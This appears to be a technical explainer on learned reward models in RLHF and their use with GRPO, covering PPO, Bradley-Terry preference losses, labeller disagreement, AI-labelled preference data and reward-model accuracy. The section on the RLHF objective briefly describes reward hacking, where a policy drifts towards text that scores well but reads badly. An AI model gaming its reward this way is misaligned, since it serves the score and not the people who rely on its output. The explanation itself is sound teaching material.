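# Learned reward models in RLHF and their use in group-relative policy optimisation

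## Standard RLHF and the parts that GRPO changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses in pairs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one algorithm for this last stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, that uses less memory and computation. GRPO keeps most of the standard method but replaces the part that determines whether a score is high or low for its prompt.

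### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a situation. A language model is already a policy, where the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Adding a given token to a text has only one possible result, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to apply the standard theory to language models unchanged. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, gives a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the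 tokens before it. Training software can differentiate this sum to compute which change to the weights would make a particular response more or less likely.

One can also treat the entire response as a single action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) prefer this view for RLHF in *Back to Basics* because the reward model scores only finished responses.

### The three steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea of learning a reward from comparisons to prominence, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network trained on their choices then supplied the reward. The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, and they judged less than 1% of what the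 agent did. The main reason to use a reward model is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and paying people to judge them all would be too expensive.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general instructions. The resulting models, InstructGPT, went through the three steps that people now call standard RLHF.

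The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting model. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy, which the trained policy should stay close to.

Next, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of a further 33,000 prompts to produce training data for the reward model. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model learns from these pairs to give the preferred response a higher score, under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that one is preferred to the other.

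In the reinforcement learning step, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy using those scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step. From this point on, the reward model entirely replaces the labellers.

The results explain why the method spread. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and labellers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. In the summarisation work, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length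 explains about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters.

### The objective

If the policy pursued the reward model's score and nothing else, it would drift into text that scores well and reads badly, a failure with the name reward hacking. Standard RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

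Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and the first term is its average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more likely the policy makes its responses than the reference policy does. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response whose log-probability is 20 higher under the policy than under the reference policy needs one extra point of reward to offset the penalty.

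Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. The second purpose does not apply when a program checks the answers, because the program was not trained on any responses. This may partly explain why many codebases for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off, as Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The case for switching it off is much weaker with a learned reward model.

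### The policy gradient, the baseline and the advantage

A score is a bare number and contains no hint of how to improve the text. Nor can calculus trace the score back through the text to the weights, because the text consists of discrete tokens drawn at random. The policy gradient gets around this by trial and error. The policy writes some responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes each response more likely or less likely according to how it scored. In a formula,

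$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the objective and $R$ is the reward, including any KL penalty. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely. The bracket in front of it determines how far to go, and whether forwards or backwards.

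The term $b(x)$ is the baseline. It can be any number that does not depend on which response the policy happened to write, and subtracting it leaves the average gradient exactly where it was. The reason is that probabilities sum to one. Averaged over the policy's own responses,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

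and a constant times zero is still zero. So the baseline introduces no bias. What it can do is remove a great deal of noise.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a policy has only two possible responses to a prompt, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores them 10 and 11. The only adjustable weight is the log-odds of the better response, so the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. With no baseline, sampling the better response gives an update of 11 × 0.5 = +5.5, and sampling the worse one gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, +0.25, is correct, but each update is at least twenty times that size, and half of them go in the wrong direction. Sampling the worse response strongly pushes up its probability because its score is positive. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 changes the two updates to 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which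 both equal +0.25. The same mechanism applies to real policies, although they have vastly more possible responses and the noise never vanishes completely.

The reward minus a good baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response did than the policy usually does on the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO and GRPO differ almost entirely in how they estimate this baseline.

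### PPO and its four networks

Writing responses with a large model is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handle this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, the current probability of a token over its probability at the time of sampling. For each token PPO maximises

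$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, the objective goes flat and the push stops. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. A token that has moved in the wrong direction still feels the full gradient, which pulls it back. (The old policy in this ratio is not the reference policy. The old policy changes with every batch, while the reference policy normally stays fixed for the whole run.)

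Clipping's reputation comes from experiments on simulated robots. Across seven tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, although the second average is negative because of a very low score on one task. Those experiments used small networks, whereas in RLHF the policy starts as a capable language model and changes slowly. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning in their runs.

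PPO takes its baseline from another network, the critic (or value network). At every token, the critic predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. This lets PPO assign different advantages to different tokens of one response, even though the reward model's score is added only at the last token and earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. Both InstructGPT and the summarisation models initialised the critic from the reward model's weights, but the reward model scores finished responses and stays frozen, while the critic makes predictions from unfinished ones and has to keep learning as the policy changes.

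PPO-based RLHF thus holds four networks in memory at once:

| Network | What it does | Changes during reinforcement learning? | In GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | Kept |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Kept |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No | Kept |
| Critic | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes | Removed |

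The critic usually needs the most memory of the three helpers because it is trained, which requires storing gradients and optimiser state as well as weights. The amount depends on its size. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, critic and reward model equally large. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. They initialised their critic from one of these reward models, so dropping the critic would have saved comparatively little memory.

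### What GRPO removes

GRPO removes the critic and keeps the reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, the reward model scores them, and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. Every token in a response shares the same advantage. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, argue that a critic is hard to train for language models because it must make accurate predictions at every token, while the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO differs from PPO mainly in how it constructs the advantage. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes this as the only difference, but Shen and colleagues point out that GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term of the objective. Removing the critic saves memory, but GRPO requires more sampling, and Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses for every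 question.

Experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that removing the critic does no harm when the scores come from a preference-trained reward model, at least for the Llama and Pythia models they tried. They tested a close relative of GRPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in which the baseline for each response is the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt. RLOO beat PPO on both of their preference datasets with every model. They also varied how much PPO relied on the critic's intermediate predictions, and the reward rose steadily as PPO relied on them less. They explain that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its gradients already have fairly little noise, and the harm from the critic's errors outweighs the benefit of reducing that noise further. These experiments did not test GRPO itself, which also divides by the spread of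 the group's scores, but they do show that RLHF can work without a critic.

### The optimiser and the source of the reward

GRPO is an optimiser that turns scores into updates, and it works the same way whatever produced the scores. People often associate it with problems that have checkable answers because DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, combined it with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the response. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish the reward source, which defines the reward, from the optimiser, which determines how to estimate advantages and how far the policy may move in one update.

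In the original GRPO experiments, Shao and colleagues trained a reward model to score the responses, rather than taking the reward directly from a checker. Its training labels were based on whether answers were correct, not on human preferences.

GRPO can also use a reward model learned from human preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists GRPO, PPO, RLOO and the older REINFORCE as alternative ways to approximately optimise the KL-regularised objective with such a reward model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) instead uses GRPO with rewards from a verifier, which might run unit tests on code or compare the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question with the right one. Its science experiments still use a verifier but replace GRPO with another optimiser, so the choice of optimiser is separate from the choice of reward source.

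A third option is to have a general-purpose language model score the output. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that rewrites questions for a search system. Part of the reward is a fixed calculation on the passages the search returns. The rest comes from a frozen judge model, which scores each rewrite against four weighted criteria derived from expert judgement. Because these criteria are written in a prompt, they are easier to read and edit than the standards a preference-trained reward model encodes in its weights.

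RLHF and RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) differ in where the reward comes from, while PPO and GRPO are optimisers that can use either kind of reward. The two kinds of reward have different errors. A unit test goes wrong when it fails to cover a case, and a programmer can find the gap by reading the test. A preference-trained reward model can give any response the wrong score, and the error isn't visible in the score itself.

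## Training a reward model on preference labels

A reward model's errors begin with its training data. A preference label records only which of two responses to a prompt is better, not a score or a reason. Some properties of the reward model's scores come from these labels, and others from the formula that connects labels to scores.

### Collecting the comparisons

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took about 80% of their 33,000 reward-model prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, and their contractors wrote the rest. They accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer. Each prompt had four to nine responses, mostly from models that had only supervised training. A contractor rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (whether it gave harmful advice, for instance), and then ranked the whole set. Contractors could declare ties, which the researchers dropped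 before training.

The researchers instructed the contractors to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These goals can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. The contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but the researchers had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because they cared most about those qualities. InstructGPT's reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the final evaluations.

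Splitting a ranking of nine responses into pairs produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on each response many times and overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The network then processes each response only once, which also takes much less computation. As Lambert points out, the averaging also stops prompts with long rankings, which produce more pairs, from dominating the loss.

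More recent datasets tend to use single pairs and several labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), describes a public dataset of 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The prompts come from two public collections of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote one response. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and gave a short written reason. They could search the web but could not use language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who judged code needed work experience in software.

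The researchers coded the six options as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. For each pair, they kept the three judgements closest to each other. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. They included pairs with a rounded average of zero in the published dataset but did not train the reward model on them.

This filtering makes the labels look much more consistent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same procedure for an earlier dataset and reported agreement at each stage in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the raw judgements, 0.84 after they removed outliers and badly split pairs, and 0.88 after they removed the zeros. The final figure covers only the judgements that remained, so it overstates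 how much people agreed overall.

A person may not agree with their own earlier judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the comparisons concerned how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, where tastes probably vary more than usual. Ties made up 26% of the judgements in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) excludes them from both training and evaluation.

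Dropping ties and pairs that annotators disagree on gives cleaner training data, but it also removes comparisons between responses of similar quality. These comparisons are likely to be common in GRPO, where all the responses in a group come from the same policy.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false. Labelling instructions can also affect a reward model's accuracy. The HelpSteer3 guidelines for code asked labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those code samples picked the correct program in just 55% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style explains the low score.

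### A language model with a single output

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the network turns the text into a list of numbers at each token position, called the hidden state, and the last layer converts this into one number for every token in the vocabulary. For the reward model, developers remove that layer and put in a linear head, which converts the hidden state into one number:

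$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as common practice. The head uses the last token because, in these models, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so only the last one reflects the entire response.

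If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the new head has only 4,097 parameters, while the rest of the network has billions. Almost everything the reward model can detect in a text therefore comes from its earlier training as a language model, although developers normally train the whole network on the preference labels, not only the head. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally do better on new data.

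The choice of starting model seems to matter little at small scale. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got similar results whether they started from plain GPT-3, from their supervised model or from a version trained on public language tasks. For the much larger HelpSteer2 models, Wang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was a better starting point after it had been trained to follow instructions than before. The InstructGPT reward model was very sensitive to the number of passes through the data, and a second pass quickly led to overfitting. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

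The reward model scores a response in one pass over the prompt and response, which takes about as much compute as generating one token, whereas a model that writes a critique before scoring may generate hundreds of tokens. This is a considerable advantage in GRPO, which needs a score for every response in every group.

### Deriving the loss

The labels contain no scores, so training needs an assumption about how scores produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The model gives the probability of this choice as

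$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

The second step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y^+)}$, which leaves only the gap $\Delta$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and large positive gaps give probabilities close to one.

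If the labels are independent of each other, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The best scores are the ones that make the observed labels most probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximising into minimising, so each pair contributes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model on preference labels as logistic regression on score differences. Unlike in the textbook version, a large neural network produces the scores.

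To find the gradient, note that the derivative of $\sigma(\Delta)$ is $\sigma(\Delta)(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ is therefore $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, and with $\phi$ for the weights of the reward model,

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r(x,y^+) - \nabla_\phi r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Training moves against this gradient, so each step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one. The factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ scales the step and is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being the preferred one.

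Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller chooses the first is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the labeller does, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeller chooses the second, the gap is −1 and the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The factor in the gradient is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the surprising label changes the weights almost three times as much.

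| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Size of gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To see how learning slows, suppose training adjusts only the head, the two hidden states are one unit apart, and the learning rate is 1. Each step then widens the reward gap by the gradient factor. A gap of 1 grows to 1.27, then 1.49, then 1.67, with each increase smaller than the last.

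*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this a form of hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned. But a pair can also look hard because its label is wrong. Once the model has a gap of 3 on some kind of comparison, a mislabelled example has a gradient factor of 0.95, against 0.05 for a correct one, so one wrong label affects the gradient about as much as twenty correct ones. This is a good reason to filter the labels, and it probably contributes to the overfitting on a second pass.

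### What the labels leave undetermined

The loss contains only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. If we add 100 to both scores in the example, they become 101.5 and 100.5, the gap is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The constant can even be different for every prompt. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt,

$$\big(r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

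A reward model with scores $r(x,y)$ and one with scores $r(x,y) + c(x)$ therefore fit any set of preference pairs equally well. For example, the constant $b$ in the linear head cancels in every pair, so its gradient is zero and the labels never train it.

Preference labels compare responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. The network gives each prompt its own offset, which shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. Sharing weights across prompts limits how much these offsets vary, but they come from the starting weights and the side effects of training, and the labels don't constrain them. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant $b$ so that responses written by their contractors scored zero on average. This sets the average level over all prompts but leaves the differences between prompts'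 offsets unchanged. GRPO compares scores only within a prompt, so the offset cancels.

The scale of the scores matters because doubling every score would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raise the predicted chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%. If many labellers judged the same pair and a fraction $p$ of them chose the first response, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1 when $p$ is 73% and 2.2 when $p$ is 90%. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that half the labellers miss. If the labels are unanimous, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops.

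### What Bradley-Terry assumes

The Bradley-Terry model has to account for every comparison with a single score per response. This makes its preferences transitive and also determines their strength, because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labellers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair, even though each comparison has a two-to-one majority.

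The logistic curve is also an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general model, which gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score, and shows that Bradley-Terry follows only under particular assumptions about those distributions. Different assumptions about them would give a differently shaped curve. The choice of curve seems a smaller concern than the others, since most reasonable curves would order a pair the same way.

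Pooling labellers is a more serious problem, because the reward model is usually trained as if one person had given all the labels. Suppose 60% of labellers choose a short answer over a detailed one. They might all find the choice difficult and lean slightly towards the short answer, or 60% might always want short answers and 40% always want detailed ones. The pooled labels are the same in both cases, so the model learns the same reward gap of 0.4. In the second case, that gap matches nobody's preferences, and a policy trained on it would learn to give everyone the short answer.

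Pooling labels does limited harm within one team of contractors. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. However, the same company had recruited and screened all the labellers, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a demographic survey were under 35.

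*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences in a far broader sample. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between responses that expressed different values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Their choices varied widely within every country. The responses of 21 language models did not vary widely, and in English they matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

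This creates a problem when preferences are collected. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and only 30% included one that stressed economic and physical security. If a set has no such response, a labeller who wants one cannot choose it, and the dataset does not record the preference. The researchers tried four training methods, including GRPO, on an existing dataset with this weakness, and none learned these preferences well. Asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised the 15% and 30% shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons for a public dataset, Community Alignment. A drawback is that such responses are less like what a policy will write during reinforcement learning,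 which is where the reward model has to be accurate.

Better data doesn't settle how to represent disagreement between labellers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the fraction of labellers who chose each response instead of recording only the winner. It trains a set of reward models so that the share of models favouring a response matches the share of labellers who do. GRPO needs a single reward for each response, so using these models with it still requires choosing a rule for combining their scores.

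Finally, even labels from a single, perfectly consistent labeller record only which response was preferred, not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if most of the better responses in a dataset are also detailed or polite, the model may learn to reward detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. For the linear head, each gradient step adds a multiple of $h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)$ to the weights $w$, so it changes the weight on every feature that differs between the two responses. Only other pairs, in which the better response is not the more detailed one, can correct this mistake.

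### Using the strength of a preference

Many datasets record how strongly a labeller preferred one response, and the standard loss ignores this. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's second family of open language models, added a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The margin raises the score gap needed for a low loss. At a gap of 1, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13 and the gradient factor from 0.27 to 0.88, so training continues to move the scores apart long after the standard loss would have nearly stopped doing so. Meta found that margins improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, but also pushed scores towards two extremes, more strongly as the margin grew. This matters for any method that uses the size of the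 scores as well as their order.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) takes the margin from the difference between two numerical ratings and rescales it to at most 1, because different datasets use different rating scales. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. For some prompts, Meta's labellers edited the chosen response to improve it further, which produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

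For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the preference strength, $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$, instead of putting the strength inside the logistic function as a margin. This has the same effect as repeating a pair two or three times in the dataset when the preference is strong, and it does not require a larger gap. At a gap of 4 and a strength of 3, the gradient factor is 0.05 with multiplication and 0.27 with a margin.

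### Ratings and attributes in place of pairs

A reward model can also learn from labels on single responses, which people call pointwise training. If the label $z$ is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one, the usual loss, which Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) give in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* for judging whether a solution is correct, treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability of acceptance:

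$$\mathcal{L} = -z \log \sigma(r) - (1 - z)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big).$$

Here the offset is no longer free. If we add 100 to every score, the loss on each unacceptable response rises to about 100. Pointwise scores can therefore have a meaning across prompts, which makes them a natural choice for questions with a fixed standard, such as whether a response is safe. (DeepSeek-R1 used a reward model trained on pairs for helpfulness and one trained on single labels for safety.)

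Rating responses individually requires all labellers to apply the same standard, and rating scales are coarse. In HelpSteer2, the same people rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and also compared them. When both responses had the same rating, labellers still had a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) combines the two formats by having labellers first check each response on its own for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the responses side by side for overall quality.

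Ratings also allow several attributes to be scored separately. HelpSteer2 trained one model with five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings as the loss. The separate scores partly explain why a response scored well. But the policy update needs a single reward, so developers must choose how to weight the attributes. Zhong and colleagues describe one system in which an additional layer of the network sets these weights according to the task.

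The HelpSteer2 data include ratings and preferences for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare the losses fairly. They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often each one gave the better response a higher score in RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 labelled pairs.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
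| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Five attribute ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness rating first, then Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The scores fall in a narrow range. With 3,000 pairs, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point, so most neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. The combination in the last row, which uses both kinds of label, is the most likely to have a real advantage over the standard loss.

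Other evidence also suggests that the choice of loss is secondary. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base. They report that every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score over seven benchmarks than the one with the standard loss, but caution that this covers only one family of models. They then trained models with the standard loss on much more data, which was also more carefully selected. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the best earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

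### Labels from an AI judge

Collecting that much data from people alone would have been impractical. A language model can instead read the prompt and both responses and pick the better one, and the reward model trains on these labels exactly as it would on human ones. Zhong and colleagues trace this method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues, who took harmlessness labels from a language model and helpfulness labels from people.

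AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on ordinary prompts. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs. Two people agreed on nearly 80% of them, a person and a language model agreed on about 80% to 90% depending on the combination, and different language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may agree this often partly because they learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. Unlike the random errors of individual labellers, shared mistakes don't average out as the dataset grows.

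One known bias is that a judge's choice can depend on which response comes first. Wang and colleagues found a difference of only 5 percentage points between the two positions in the human HelpSteer2 labels, and cite earlier measurements of between 25% and 75% for AI judges. In their HelpSteer3 work, they add that GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, tends to favour its own responses, and that its accuracy as a judge limits the quality of any dataset it labels.

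Liu and colleagues tried to keep human judgement in the process while having language models do most of the labelling. They began with public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, whose existing labels they did not trust. People carefully checked a small portion, using search engines and language models as aids but making the final decisions themselves. Language models labelled a larger portion, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples and the two responses in random order. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model did badly on, labelled them in the same way, and repeated the cycle eight times.

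The rule for choosing new pairs uses $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives the correct label; the same quantity appears in the gradient. If $p$ is above one half, the researchers retrieve $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up. Otherwise they retrieve the maximum of eight. A pair with $p = 0.73$ thus leads to three new ones. Compared with training longer on the same pairs, this method puts the additional effort into new examples, so a single bad label has less influence.

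These cycles produced about a million pairs. A further stage, with no human involvement, used the best reward model so far to check the existing labels on tens of millions more. Where the model's prediction matched a label with enough confidence, the pair went straight into the dataset. A second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified, served as an additional check. Of the 40 million pairs collected, 26 million remained for training the final models. The automatic stage is good at removing labels that contradict what the reward model has already learned, but much less able to find a bias that the model shares with the labels.

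## How well reward-model scores rank responses

The simplest test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the labeller's preferred response the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the two scores counts, so accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between them or on any constant added to both.

### Accuracy and labeller agreement

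Labellers disagree, so no reward model can match all of their choices. In the InstructGPT work, the reward models predicted a labeller's choice with 72% accuracy, which is about as well as another labeller would have done, since the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

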